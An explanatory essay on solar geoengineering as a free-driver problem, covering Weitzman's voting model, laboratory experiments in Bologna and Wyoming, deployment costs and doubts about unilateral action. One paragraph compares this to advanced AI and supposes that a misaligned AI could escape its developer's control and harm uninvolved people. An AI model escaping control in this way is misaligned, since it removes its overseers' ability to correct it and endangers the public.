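# The free-driver problem: solar geoengineering and the unilateral deployment of advanced AI

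## Free riding, free driving and solar geoengineering

A free driver is an actor that can cheaply change something everyone shares, and that sets it at the level it prefers, leaving everyone else to live with the result. Economists coined the term for solar geoengineering, the cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight, which a single country might be able to afford and which would alter the climate of every other country. *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2018) identifies the free driver as the country with the strongest incentive for cooling.

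The term "free driver" plays on "free rider", someone who enjoys a shared benefit and leaves others to provide it. Free riding results in too little of something that nearly everyone wants, whereas free driving results in more of something than most of those affected would have chosen.

### Externalities and free riding

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the actor, who therefore has little reason to consider it. A return flight across the United States adds about one ton of carbon dioxide to the air per passenger. In *Playing God*, a 2012 *Foreign Policy* article, the economists Wagner and Weitzman put the damage from each ton at $20 or more and observed that airlines do not add the $20 to the fare. Passengers therefore pay less for the trip, while other people, many not yet born, bear the damage.

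Some externalities affect everyone. A public good benefits everyone once it exists, because nobody can exclude others from it and one person's use leaves no less for the rest. A lighthouse is the textbook example, and a stable climate is a much larger one. A public bad harms everyone in the same way. The same thing can be a good for some people and a bad for others. A cooler planet, for example, might save harvests in a hot country and shorten the growing season in a cold one.

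Public goods invite free riding, and a small example shows why. Suppose that four countries must each decide whether to cut their emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 6 units, and brings 3 units of benefit to each of the four, the cutting country included. One country's net gain then depends on its own choice and on how many of the others cut:

| | No other country cuts | One other cuts | Two others cut | All three others cut |
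|---|---|---|---|---|
| This country cuts | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| This country does not cut | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

If all four countries cut, each receives 12 and pays 6, which leaves it 6 better off than if none had cut. But a country that holds back while the other three cut gets 9. Whatever the others do, a country is 3 better off holding back, because its own cut costs it 6 and returns only 3. If all four governments reason this way, none cuts and each gets nothing instead of 6.

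Climate politics has other obstacles, including the short election cycles, partisanship and fossil-fuel industry that Wagner and Weitzman mention, and real countries are far from identical. The example isolates one difficulty that would remain even among well-run governments that agreed about the science.

### How particles cool the planet

Clouds, airborne particles, gases and the ground reflect about 30 per cent of incoming sunlight back into space, according to the Royal Society's briefing *Solar radiation modification* (2025). The Earth absorbs the rest and emits energy as infrared radiation. Greenhouse gases trap some of that radiation, so the planet warms as they accumulate. Solar geoengineering reduces incoming sunlight without removing the gases. The required change is small. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, refers to blocking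 roughly 1 per cent of incoming sunlight.

The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would carry sulfur dioxide, or some other source of reflective particles, into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins about 8 km up at high latitudes and closer to 20 km up in the tropics. The sulfur dioxide would turn into fine sulfate particles over some weeks, and these would scatter part of the sunlight back to space. Such particles typically last one to two years in the stratosphere, but only days or weeks low in the atmosphere, partly because rain washes them out. Winds spread them around the hemisphere over a few months, and particles that enter near the equator can reach both hemispheres. A country that used this method to cool itself would therefore also cool its neighbours and rivals.

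The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 put about 20 million tons of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere. Economists, including Weitzman, usually estimate that this lowered the Earth's average surface temperature by about 0.5 °C over the following year or two. The Royal Society now estimates a lower peak drop of around 0.3 °C. On either estimate, the eruption is good evidence that stratospheric particles cool the planet quickly. It is weaker evidence about what decades of steady injection would do, because the particles from one eruption disappear before the climate has fully responded.

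Pinatubo also helps show why the method is cheap. Wagner and Weitzman say those 20 million tons temporarily offset the warming from 1,100 billion tons of carbon dioxide, or about 55,000 tons for each ton of sulfur dioxide. With the newer temperature figure, the ratio would still be over 30,000 to one. The particles need regular replacement, but a fleet of aircraft can do that, whereas cutting emissions means changing power stations, vehicles, factories and farms in most countries. *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering* (Barrett 2007) estimated that just stabilising the concentration of carbon dioxide would require a worldwide emissions cut of 60 to 80 per cent. It cited a 1992 estimate by an American expert panel that particle injection would cost pennies per ton of carbon dioxide offset. By comparison, Wagner and Weitzman put the cost of reducing emissions at dollars per ton.

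Those estimates are old, and they cover only the direct cost of delivering the material, not any harm the cooling does. Some limits of the method are certain. It does nothing about the carbon dioxide that is making the oceans more acidic, and if injections stopped suddenly, the warming they had masked would return within a decade or two. Other effects depend on who runs the programme and how. In climate models, injection confined to the equator or to one hemisphere can produce large shifts in tropical rainfall, and the Royal Society warns that a nation acting alone, in its own interest, could cause such regional effects in other countries. That nation would pay the small direct cost, but the harm to other countries might be larger.

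### Where the idea came from

Schelling was the first economist to see how the low price of geoengineering would change climate politics, and he was quite hopeful about it. In *The economic diplomacy of geoengineering* (1996), he suggested that putting things in the stratosphere or in orbit might "immensely simplify" greenhouse policy, because it would not depend on the behaviour of whole populations, national regulations or universal participation. Governments would have to settle what to do, how much to do and who should pay, and Schelling regarded international cost sharing as a familiar kind of problem. Weitzman later credited him with seeing that cheap geoengineering reverses the climate problem.

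Barrett's more worrying conclusion from the same low price was that somebody would try a cooling programme if it benefited any single country by more than its full cost. Such a country would do better by paying for the whole programme than by going without it. More than one country might qualify, so the one that acts need not be the one with the most to gain. If no country's benefit is that large, a group of countries could still pool its resources, though doing nothing is then also a stable outcome.

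Barrett made a quick calculation of whether the United States would meet the condition, using an estimate from 2000 that climate change would cost it the equivalent of about $2.5 billion a year. He compared this with two estimates of the price of cooling. At $1 billion a year, the United States would come out ahead on its own, but at about $8 billion it would not. On those numbers, the economics were less one-sided than the word "incredible" in his title suggests. Larger estimates of climate damage make the condition much easier to satisfy, and five years later Wagner and Weitzman put the worldwide damage from emissions in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

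The condition includes the benefit to one country, B₁, but not the losses of the others. Suppose that one of the four countries in the earlier example can cool the planet at a cost of 1, gains 5 from doing so, and leaves each of the other three 2 worse off. It comes out 4 ahead while the others lose 6 in total, and it will go ahead unless they can stop it or pay it not to. Barrett noted that, on the estimates he had, Russia, China and Canada were expected to gain from gradual warming, and that they might object to another country's cooling or even try to reverse it. For him the central problem had become one of governance, namely who should decide whether to use the technology and under what circumstances.

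Wagner and Weitzman gave the problem its name. "Free" refers to how little the technology costs its user, and "driver" to the fact that one actor can deploy it alone. They described the diplomatic task as coordinating "international inaction" while governments worked out what to do, which is nearly the reverse of the usual climate negotiation. They also predicted that the free-driver effect would "all but guarantee" that the world faces a choice about geoengineering at some point. That prediction depends on how governments behave, and low cost alone does not establish it.

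Weitzman's 2015 article supplied the theory, with a formal model in which free driving leads to over-provision, whereas free riding leads to under-provision. He treated geoengineering as one of a wider class of externalities that he thought might be easier to govern than emissions in one respect. An agreement to cut emissions has to divide a large cost among countries that would each prefer a smaller share, but an agreement on cooling does not, so countries might settle the amount by a vote. Weitzman called the work exploratory and said it rested on very strong assumptions.

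### How separate efforts combine

Whether one actor can determine what everyone gets depends partly on how separate efforts combine. Economists once assumed that efforts simply add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules: under weakest-link, the smallest effort sets the outcome for everyone, and under best-shot, the largest does. If three actors put in efforts of 5, 3 and 1, everyone gets 9 under addition, 1 under weakest-link and 5 under best-shot.

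Under the sum rule, everyone gets 9. Emission cuts work like this, since avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide does the same good wherever it would have been emitted. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets 1, the smallest effort. The usual illustration is a sea wall around a low island, where each landowner builds the stretch along his own shore and the water comes in at the lowest point. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets 5, the largest effort. If three laboratories look for a vaccine and the world adopts the best one, the two weaker results add nothing.

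Hirshleifer showed that under-provision of a public good is milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and worse under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a landowner who neglects his stretch of a dike floods his own fields as well as everyone else's, so he has a reason to maintain it. Under the best-shot rule, a laboratory can save its money if it expects another to succeed.

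In the theory of free driving, one actor's effort also decides the outcome, but the theory predicts too much cooling because cooling would be cheap and countries disagree about how much of it they want. Hirshleifer, by contrast, was analysing a good that everyone values and that is expensive enough to leave to somebody else. Particles from several countries would add up in the stratosphere, as under the sum rule. But if one country wants 1 °C of cooling and another has already produced 2 °C, the first will add nothing and has no way to remove the extra degree. The world therefore gets the amount preferred by whichever capable country wants the most, which is the same result as under the best-shot rule. The result would be different if other countries could cancel the cooling, a possibility that Heyen and colleagues examine under the name of counter-geoengineering.

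Advanced AI now raises a similar worry. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could harm people who had no part in the decision to build it if it were powerful enough to escape its developer's control. One developer might then set the level of danger for everyone, as one country might set the temperature with its aircraft, though it is not obvious that the developer would be acting for a free driver's reasons.

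## The free-driver model and its laboratory tests

Weitzman first circulated his model of free driving as a working paper in 2012. It concerns things that everyone shares but that people want in different amounts. He called such a thing a "gob" because it may be good or bad. Even a single country may welcome the first few units and dislike the rest. He defined a free-driver externality as a public gob that costs nothing to produce, or so little that the cost doesn't affect anyone's choice.

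### Ideal points and losses

Each nation i in the model has an ideal point xᵢ, the level of the gob that all its citizens like best. With solar geoengineering, this is the amount of sulfate in the stratosphere that best offsets the harm climate change does to them. An ideal point can be zero but not negative, so no nation wants the planet to be warmer than it would be without intervention.

The world gets a single level, y, and each citizen loses something if y differs from his nation's ideal point:

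- if y is above xᵢ, the loss is λ × (y − xᵢ)
- if y is below xᵢ, the loss is (1 − λ) × (xᵢ − y)

The number λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much a unit of excess harms a citizen relative to a unit of shortfall. If λ is 3/4, a citizen loses 0.75 for each unit of excess and 0.25 for each unit of shortfall.

Weitzman based this lopsided loss on an analogy with a criminal court, where convicting an innocent person seems much worse than acquitting a guilty one. He thought that too much geoengineering might likewise be more dangerous than too little, though he conceded that the reverse could hold in some scenarios. He chose 3/4 "somewhat arbitrarily" and suggested that a more cautious person might prefer 4/5 and a less cautious one 2/3.

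Without an agreement, any nation can raise the level for free and no nation can lower it. The level therefore ends up at the highest of the nations' ideal points, and Weitzman called the nation with that ideal point the dominant free driver. This is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no nation can do better by changing only its own choice.

Weitzman defined the best level for the world as the one that minimizes the sum of all citizens' losses. Suppose that a fraction F of the world's people have ideal points at or below the current level. Raising the level slightly increases each of their losses by λ per unit and reduces everyone else's by 1 − λ per unit. This lowers the total if (1 − F)(1 − λ) is greater than Fλ, which simplifies to F being less than 1 − λ. The social optimum is therefore the level at which F reaches 1 − λ, which is one quarter when λ is 3/4. Weitzman's main theorem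 is that a supermajority vote with the right threshold would select the same level.

### Five nations

Take five nations with equal populations, ideal points of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and λ at 3/4. The table gives the loss per citizen in each nation under a ban, at a level of 1, and under free driving:

| Nation's ideal point | Ban (level 0) | Level 1 | Free driving (level 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
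| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4.25** | **4.0** | **24.75** |

The optimal level is 1. At level 0, only one of the five nations has as much as it wants, which is less than a quarter of the people, so an increase is worthwhile. At level 1, two nations do, and a further unit would raise their combined losses by 1.5 while reducing those of the other three by only 0.75.

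Free driving does about six times as much damage as the optimum. By raising the level of the gob from 1 to 10, the free driver reduces its own damage by 2.25 but adds 23 to the other four nations' combined damage. A ban is almost as good as the optimum in this example because most nations want very little of the gob.

If the fifth nation wanted 20 instead of 10, the free-driven level would double, but the optimum would stay at 1, because it depends on how many people want more, not on how much more they want. A nation's population therefore affects the optimum but not the free-driven level. The highest ideal point would be the best level for the world only if at least three quarters of the world's people shared it.

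A ban does better than free driving in the table, but it can do worse when every nation wants a large amount of the gob. Suppose the ideal points are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The optimum is 7, with a total loss of 2.25. Free driving produces a loss of 7.5, because the five nations overshoot by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 units at 0.75 each. A ban produces a loss of 10, because together they fall 40 units short at 0.25 each. Weitzman acknowledged this possibility in a footnote. With equal populations, the two loss formulas imply that free driving beats a ban whenever the average ideal point is more than λ times the highest one. That threshold is 7.5 in both examples, while the average is 3.4 in the first and 8 in the second.

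So in the model, either prohibition or letting the free driver go ahead can be better, depending on whether the free driver is an outlier or merely the keenest member of a group that broadly agrees. Severe warming might move the world from the first case towards the second.

### What the result depends on

The model's result depends largely on the assumption that the action cannot be undone. If others could undo it freely, the nation that wanted none of the gob would remove all ten units, the nation that wanted ten would put them back, and this could continue forever. At any level, at least one nation would gain by changing it. Weitzman called this case "anarchy with an undefined outcome" and set it aside for solar geoengineering because he considered counter-geoengineering difficult. In many real cases, reversal would be possible but expensive or limited in scale. The two sides may then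 reach an equilibrium in which they spend a great deal working against each other.

*Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) criticises Weitzman's game for leaving out sanctions and counter-geoengineering. The criticism about sanctions is stronger, because Weitzman did consider counter-geoengineering and openly assumed it away. A country that expected to lose its export markets if it cooled the planet by ten units might well choose fewer, even though ten would give it the best climate.

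Economists continue to build on the assumption. In *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a model of climate risk and asset prices, a vulnerable region adds its own cooling to any programme that lets the temperature rise above a threshold. The other countries know this, so they may cool the planet to the threshold themselves before the vulnerable region acts. The region that most needs cooling then determines the temperature even if other countries do the cooling.

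Another assumption is that the gob is free. If production is costly, a nation will add a unit only if its own gain exceeds the cost. With gains expressed per citizen, each of the five nations with ideal points from 6 to 10 gains 0.25 from the first unit. If a unit costs 0.20, any of them will supply it. If it costs 0.30, none will, although the five would gain 1.25 between them, so free driving turns into free riding. Barrett made the same comparison for a whole cooling programme when he asked whether its benefit to one country would exceed its full cost.

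If each further unit costs more than the last, the boundary is less sharp. Heyen and Tavoni (2024), in *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering*, review two-country models of this kind. If the countries have similar ideal points, or if deployment is expensive enough, both deploy some geoengineering and the total is too low for both. If their ideal points are far apart, or if deployment is cheap enough, the country that wants more geoengineering deploys beyond the other's ideal point. Free driving therefore requires both substantial disagreement and low deployment costs.

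Weitzman also gave everyone the same two slopes, so that a unit too much hurts every citizen equally, as does a unit too little. He admitted that he had no strong foundation for this assumption. It affects the optimum but not the free-driven level, because the keenest nation will go to its ideal point however steep its losses are. Suppose that in the first example the nation with the ideal point of 10 loses 4 instead of 0.25 for each unit of shortfall, because its harvests are failing. Each unit of increase from 4 to 10 then adds 3 to the other four nations' combined losses and reduces the fifth's by 4. The best level for the world becomes 10, which is also what the free driver would choose. Weitzman introduced his free driver as a nation "under climate siege", and such a nation could plausibly have steeper losses than its neighbours.

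Other loss functions change the optimum too. If losses grow with the square of the distance from the ideal point, equally in both directions, the best compromise is the average of the ideal points, which is 3.4 in the first example. A free driver would still choose 10, so free driving still leads to too much of the gob, though the size of the excess changes.

The model also simplifies what countries choose and what they know. Each country chooses a single number, but a real programme would also have to settle where to inject the particles, and two countries that agreed on the global temperature might still disagree about rainfall. Each country in the model also knows its own ideal point, whereas a real government would have only an uncertain estimate. Heyen and Tavoni describe a model in which two countries differ in how far they trust their knowledge of side effects, and the more confident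 country deploys more. The free driver could then be the more confident country, even if another country had a greater need for cooling.

### A first test in Bologna

Even if the incentives are as Weitzman described, people might not follow them. They might hold back out of fairness or misjudge what the others will do. *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) reports the first laboratory test, with 144 students at the University of Bologna. The instructions used the word "production" for geoengineering and never mentioned the climate.

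The students played in teams of two. The researchers chose teams because groups tend to decide more rationally than individuals, and because a pair that has to agree is at least a crude imitation of a government. The two members had a minute or two to talk, and then each had to enter the same decision. Every team kept one ideal point, 2, 6 or 10, for the whole session. In each round it received 150 tokens and chose how much to produce, from 0 to 15 units. Its earnings were

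150 − 4 × |own production| − 10 × |group's total production − own ideal point|

where the vertical bars mean that only the size of a number counts, not its sign. Production therefore cost 4 tokens per unit, and each unit of distance from the ideal point cost 10, whether the group had produced too much or too little. Because 4 is less than 10, a team below its ideal point always gained by producing another unit, even if it had to pay for the unit alone. The researchers had built the condition for free driving into the payoffs.

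The teams played ten rounds in groups of two and then fifteen rounds in groups of six, with two teams at each ideal point. For a group of six, the best total is 6. Going from 6 to 7 would save 20 tokens for the two teams with the highest ideal point but cost the other four 40, plus 4 for the extra unit. But in equilibrium, the two teams with the highest ideal point produce 10 between them and the other four produce nothing.

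The groups produced an average level of 9.8, very close to this prediction. The two keenest teams accounted for 86 per cent of production, and in 37 per cent of cases they split it equally between them. They earned an average of 115 tokens per round, while the teams with an ideal point of 2 earned 70. The teams showed little restraint, whereas Abatayo and colleagues note that players are often more generous in dictator games, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. They suggest that the use of teams, the equal starting endowments and the repeated rounds may explain the difference.

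In a second version of the game, teams could also choose negative production, down to −15, which cancelled other teams' production at the same price, the equivalent of counter-geoengineering. In equilibrium, the teams that want 10 produce the maximum of 15 each, the teams that want 2 cancel the maximum of 15 each, and the middle teams produce 6 between them. The group reaches exactly the right level, but it pays for 66 units of production and cancellation when 6 units of production would have been enough.

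The table compares the results with the predictions, and with what the payoff formula would give a group in which nobody produced anything:

| Groups of six | Level | Total earnings per round | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody produces | 0 | 540 | 75% |
| Best possible outcome | 6 | 716 | 100% |
| Production only, predicted | 10 | 620 | 87% |
| Production only, observed | 9.8 on average | about 588 | 82% |
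| With cancelling, predicted | 6 | 476 | 67% |
| With cancelling, observed | 6.0 on average | about 246 | 34% |

The percentages include the 900 tokens that the researchers gave each group at the start of a round. A larger gift would have made every outcome look closer to the maximum, so it also helps to look at the tokens lost. Even in the best case, a group lost 184 tokens because its members disagreed. Groups lost about 312 under free driving and about 654 with cancelling.

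Free driving left the groups better off than if nobody had produced anything (the first row of the table), since the average ideal point was 6 and nobody's was zero. When players could cancel each other's production, the groups did much worse than if nobody had produced anything, as theory predicted. In this game, an enforced ban on production would therefore have been a poor remedy for free driving but a good one for the conflict that cancelling allowed.

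### Why the ability to cancel made things worse

In the Bologna experiment, wasted effort caused less than half of the loss from cancelling, though in theory it causes all of it. The contest was milder than predicted, and the effort wasted on it cost groups 22 per cent of the maximum earnings. Missing the target cost them another 44 per cent. The average level was 5.97, very close to the target of 6, but groups hit 6 in only 4.4 per cent of rounds. The level was zero or below in about 23 per cent of rounds and 15 or higher in about 16 per cent.

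Groups with the same average can have very different losses in a game like this. If a group lands on −4 in one round and 16 in the next, its average is 6, but in each round its members are a total of 60 units from their ideal points and lose 600 tokens. At a steady 6, they would lose 160 tokens each round. The climate equivalent would be a temperature that was right on average but swung wildly.

Abatayo and colleagues think the swings came from uncertainty about what other teams would do. When teams could only produce, the four with lower ideal points did best by producing nothing, whether the others slightly overshot or undershot. Only the two teams with the highest ideal points had to adjust to each other. When teams could also cancel, every team's best choice depended on what all the others did. Many teams also stopped short of the 15-unit limit, perhaps because they hoped to avoid an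 escalation. If all the teams had gone to the limit, their efforts would have offset each other exactly, but their moderate and unpredictable efforts did not. The researchers observe that this restraint cost the groups more than the escalation it might have prevented.

All the teams suffered, including those that had gained a means of defence:

| Team's ideal point | Average earnings, production only | Average earnings with cancelling |
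|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 33 |
| 6 | 109 | 67 |
| 10 | 115 | 23 |

The middle teams should have gained from cancelling under the payoff formula, earning 138 instead of 110, because the two extremes would offset each other and leave the middle teams to set the level. Instead, the middle teams' earnings fell by almost 40 per cent.

The number of players made a large difference. In groups of two, missing the target cost only 8 per cent of the maximum earnings, even with cancelling. In groups of six, the loss shrank as the teams gained experience but never disappeared. The evidence on this point is fairly thin, because the study had only six groups of six in each version of the game, and the fifteen rounds each group played are not independent of each other. A fall as large as the one from 82 to 34 per cent stands out even in so small a sample, but the exact percentages could easily be different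 in another.

Teams in the counter-geoengineering game also had no chance to threaten counter-geoengineering before anyone acted, though such threats might be what makes it useful. All the teams moved at once and could not talk to other teams. In a follow-up, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues let participants pay each other to change their production, but this had only a modest effect.

### A second test in Wyoming

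In *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict* (2024), Cherry, Kroll and colleagues repeated the test with 192 students at the University of Wyoming. They kept the costs of 4 and 10 tokens and the ideal points of 2, 6 and 10, but changed much else. The participants decided alone and could not communicate. They played in groups of three, with one person at each ideal point. The researchers reshuffled the groups and the ideal points every round, so nobody could build a reputation or repay a favour.

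They also added two complications. In some groups the players had unequal endowments of 100, 150 and 200 tokens, to represent rich and poor countries. In others the level followed Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, so that only the largest individual effort counted. Each player could produce at most a tenth of his endowment, which meant that even the poorest could reach 10 units alone. These were the averages when players could not cancel each other's production:

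| | Equal endowments | Unequal endowments | Best-shot rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted level | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Level the group received | 10.01 | 9.15 | 9.48 |
| Produced by the player who wanted 10 | 6.40 | 6.79 | 9.11 |
| Produced by the player who wanted 6 | 2.41 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Produced by the player who wanted 2 | 1.21 | 0.47 | 2.62 |

The best level for the group was again 6, so every version of the game produced too much geoengineering. The excess therefore does not depend on teams, discussion or a stable set of partners.

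Individual players behaved less extremely than predicted. In theory the keenest player produces 10 and the other two nothing, but with equal endowments the keenest player produced only 6.40 on average. The other two produced 3.62 between them, so the keenest needed to add only 6.38 to reach 10. On average, then, the keenest players produced almost exactly the amount that served their own interests. Their lower production was probably not self-restraint, and so not a reason for optimism about free drivers.

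The results under the best-shot rule support this reading. Smaller contributions did not count towards the level, so the keenest player had no reason to cut back in response to them, and average production rose to 9.11. The other players still produced, and about 6 units per group went to waste. In 39 of the 260 groups, one of them produced more than the player who wanted 10. Cherry and colleagues compare the wasted effort to spending on lobbying, long negotiations or spare capacity. The wasted effort may also have come from confusion, since most of these 39 cases occurred in the first half of the session.

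Unequal endowments lowered the level slightly, from 10.01 to 9.15, although Abatayo and colleagues had expected that inequality might make free driving worse. The reduction came mainly from the players who wanted less. Together they produced 2.36, so the player who wanted the most needed to produce 7.64 to reach 10, but stopped at 6.79. Cherry and colleagues tested whether inequality mattered, not why, and the result does not show that a poorer free driver would be more restrained.

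Groups with unequal endowments earned 82 per cent of the maximum, nearly as much as they would in the free-driver equilibrium. By the paper's payoff formula, players with 450 tokens between them would earn 290 in equilibrium out of a possible 346, or 84 per cent. The paper's table of predictions puts the equilibrium at 92.5 per cent, which is inconsistent with that formula.

When players could cancel each other's production, the average level was 6.06 with equal endowments and 6.45 with unequal ones, close to the best level in both cases. Players used less effort than predicted, with a total of 19.3 units under equal endowments against a predicted average of 36. Yet the groups earned only between 25 and 50 per cent of the maximum, below the predicted range of 59 to 68 per cent for equal endowments. As in Bologna, the loss came partly from conflict and partly from poor coordination. Groups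 with larger equal endowments also reached higher levels, 7.75 with 200 tokens each against 3.64 with 100, although theory predicts 6 for both.

### From students to states

The two experiments are good evidence for the narrow claim that people with the incentives Weitzman described produce too much, and that ordinary fairness towards strangers does not prevent it. The results on cancelling are more surprising, because theory did not predict how badly the groups would miss the target. These results are a reason to doubt that adding more players with the power to intervene would cancel out the damage.

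Neither experiment can show that any government has such incentives. The researchers decided that somebody would want 10 units, that a unit would cost 4 tokens and that missing a unit would cost 10. They told all the players everyone's ideal point, and the effect of each unit produced was certain and immediate. A student who thought geoengineering was reckless, or that it would anger neighbouring countries, had no reason to act on that opinion in a game about "production". The stakes were also small. The gap between the best-paid and worst-paid teams in Bologna was 45 tokens per round, or a little over 20 euro cents.

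Many climate experiments have similar limits. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, surveys 165 studies, most of them about cutting emissions. Of these, 92 used only students and 51 described the game in neutral terms. The survey found no direct comparison of neutral wording with wording about the climate, so the size of any effect is unknown. It also cites two studies in which cooperation in a game poorly predicted whether the same people would donate carbon credits.

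Martin and colleagues recommend that anyone applying a game to policy ask whether it has the same basic incentives and information as the real problem. By that standard, the free-driver games suit some questions better than others, because they reproduce a conflict over one shared level and the low cost of changing it, but omit side effects, lasting changes from one round to the next, and uncertainty about who did what.

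The use of students may matter less than it seems. Kertzer's 2022 meta-analysis compared how political elites and ordinary citizens responded to the same experiments and found a significant difference in only 19 of 162 comparisons. A later check, *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this result survived many robustness tests. A head of government might still choose a different number of units than a student in Bologna, because the comparisons concerned how a change in the experiment altered people's answers rather than the answers themselves. Most heads of government also do not decide such things alone.

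Heyen and Tavoni regard that last difficulty as a general weakness of the field. Both theory and experiments usually treat a country as one decision-maker, whereas elections, ministries and lobbies shape real policy. In some models of emissions policy, voters deliberately elect a leader who cares less about the environment than they do, so that other countries have to make more of the cuts. Voters who feared cooling might likewise choose a leader who would threaten to resist it. Heyen and Tavoni knew of no experiment that had tested this with a public gob, and they expected that delegation could either raise or lower the amount of geoengineering.

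The fixed price may be the most serious gap. A team in Bologna could push the level to 10 for 4 tokens per unit, and nobody could fine it, cut off its trade or attack it afterwards. Abatayo and colleagues mention that the possibility of military intervention might limit free driving. Other governments' responses to a real cooling programme could hurt the government running it far more than paying for the aircraft would.

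## Whether one state could cool the planet alone

A free driver has to pay for the cooling, carry it out, and keep it going while other governments object. Engineers have studied the first two in some detail. Keeping it going despite objections depends on power politics, and sceptics think almost no one could do it.

### The price of cooling

Weitzman cited a 2012 engineering study by McClellan and colleagues, which put the cost of a programme at about $8 billion a year. McClellan's team thought modified business jets could do the work. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, checked with the manufacturers, who confirmed that those jets cannot fly above about 16 km. Injections in the tropics may have to reach 20 km. Fighter aircraft have climbed to about 18 km, but they cannot stay there. The claim had already spread to the Intergovernmental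 Panel on Climate Change, which reported "high agreement" in 2018 that modified aircraft could do the job, citing McClellan's study and two others that relied largely on the same team's work.

Smith and Wagner concluded that no existing aircraft would do, so they sketched a new one. It would weigh about as much as a large single-aisle airliner, with double the wing area and four engines instead of two. It would carry 25 tons of molten sulfur to nearly 20 km and burn it there to make sulfur dioxide. They allowed seven years for development and about $3.6 billion in spending before operations began. Over the next fifteen years the programme would cost an average of $2.25 billion a year, and it would grow like this:

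| Year of programme | Aircraft | Flights per year | Sulfur dioxide (million tons) | Cost that year | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4,007 | 0.2 | $0.3 billion | 0.02 °C |
| 5 | 34 | 20,036 | 1.0 | $1.4 billion | 0.10 °C |
| 10 | 65 | 40,073 | 2.0 | $2.8 billion | 0.20 °C |
| 15 | 95 | 60,109 | 3.0 | $4.1 billion | 0.30 °C |

These are small amounts of cooling. Smith and Wagner's programme would offset only half of the further warming expected after its start date, so the planet would keep warming at half the rate. On their assumptions, a full degree of cooling would take about 10 million tons of sulfur dioxide a year and, at $1,400 a ton, cost about $14 billion annually. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, consider a programme that cools the planet by 1 °C by 2050. Citing a 2020 study by Smith, they put the annual cost of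 a large deployment in the tens of billions of dollars. Estimates have risen since 2018 at least partly because they are for larger programmes.

All these figures cover only delivery. Smith and Wagner left out the cost of monitoring the effects. As a rough stand-in, they mentioned the $3 billion a year that the United States was spending on global change research, which would raise their total to $5.25 billion. Legal Planet's *Don't Believe Everything That You Read* (2018) argued more broadly that the relevant costs include more than deployment, and Wagner agreed. The 2018 estimates also stop after fifteen years, although the aircraft might have to fly for many decades, and they leave out compensation for countries that the cooling harmed.

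Major economies could afford even the higher figures, and Horton and colleagues think the largest companies and richest individuals perhaps could too. At the 2018 prices, Smith and Wagner thought dozens of countries had both the money and the expertise. About 50 had military budgets of more than $3 billion.

### The sceptics' case

Seven years later, Smith and his co-authors reduced the dozens of states to ten that could build and run a large programme. Only two of those, the United States and China, could do so against strong opposition. The number fell because the later paper also considered the aircraft industry, airfields and political power that a programme would need, not because of the price of cooling. Other writers had been pointing to such obstacles for years.

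Horton (2011), in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism*, argued that the fear of one country acting alone rested on unexamined assumptions. He thought a cooling programme could succeed only if it fit with what other states were doing about emissions and cooling, and only if nobody tried to cancel it. He called this a "logic of multilateralism". The first condition does little to undermine Weitzman's model, because a free driver can add less cooling if other countries cool the planet a little, and more if they emit more. The second is a serious objection, since Weitzman had assumed that nobody would cancel the cooling.

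Parson (2013), in *Climate Engineering in Global Climate Governance*, argued that significant cooling requires a continuous supply of material, and therefore aircraft, airfields and depots that a rival can see and attack. The operation would be visible even in its first year, when Smith and Wagner estimate that airliner-sized aircraft would make some 4,000 flights from bases on both sides of the equator. Besides money, a state would need territory, diplomatic weight and enough military force to deter an attack. Parson thought that these requirements excluded billionaires, terrorists and most governments, leaving a few major powers, probably fewer than a dozen, and fewer still if other powerful states objected strongly.

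Horton and colleagues think only the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil have companies that could develop the aircraft. Those companies depend so heavily on their governments that a billionaire could not order a fleet that the manufacturer's government opposed. The supply of airframes may be less restricted than this, because Smith and Wagner expected small makers of experimental aircraft to build their plane, but they still expected the engines to come from a major manufacturer such as GE or Rolls-Royce.

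The programme would also need airfields in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres, because cooling only one hemisphere would shift the tropical rains. Six of the ten states have access to such airfields today, and the other four might be able to get it.

The remaining obstacle is other governments. Horton and colleagues imagine that India starts a programme that both the United States and China oppose. India's pharmaceutical industry needs ingredients from China, and its armed forces need equipment and spare parts from Russia, which increasingly depends on China. Either superpower could also attack India's digital infrastructure.

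Halstead, who made a similar case in 2018, has also used India as an example. He thinks India clearly would not launch a programme that dramatically changed China's weather without China's agreement, because the risk of war would be enormous. In his view, unilateral deployment is not a serious danger as long as some major powers object, though he acknowledges that many experts disagree. He also believes the usual cost estimates are too low, plausibly by a factor of ten.

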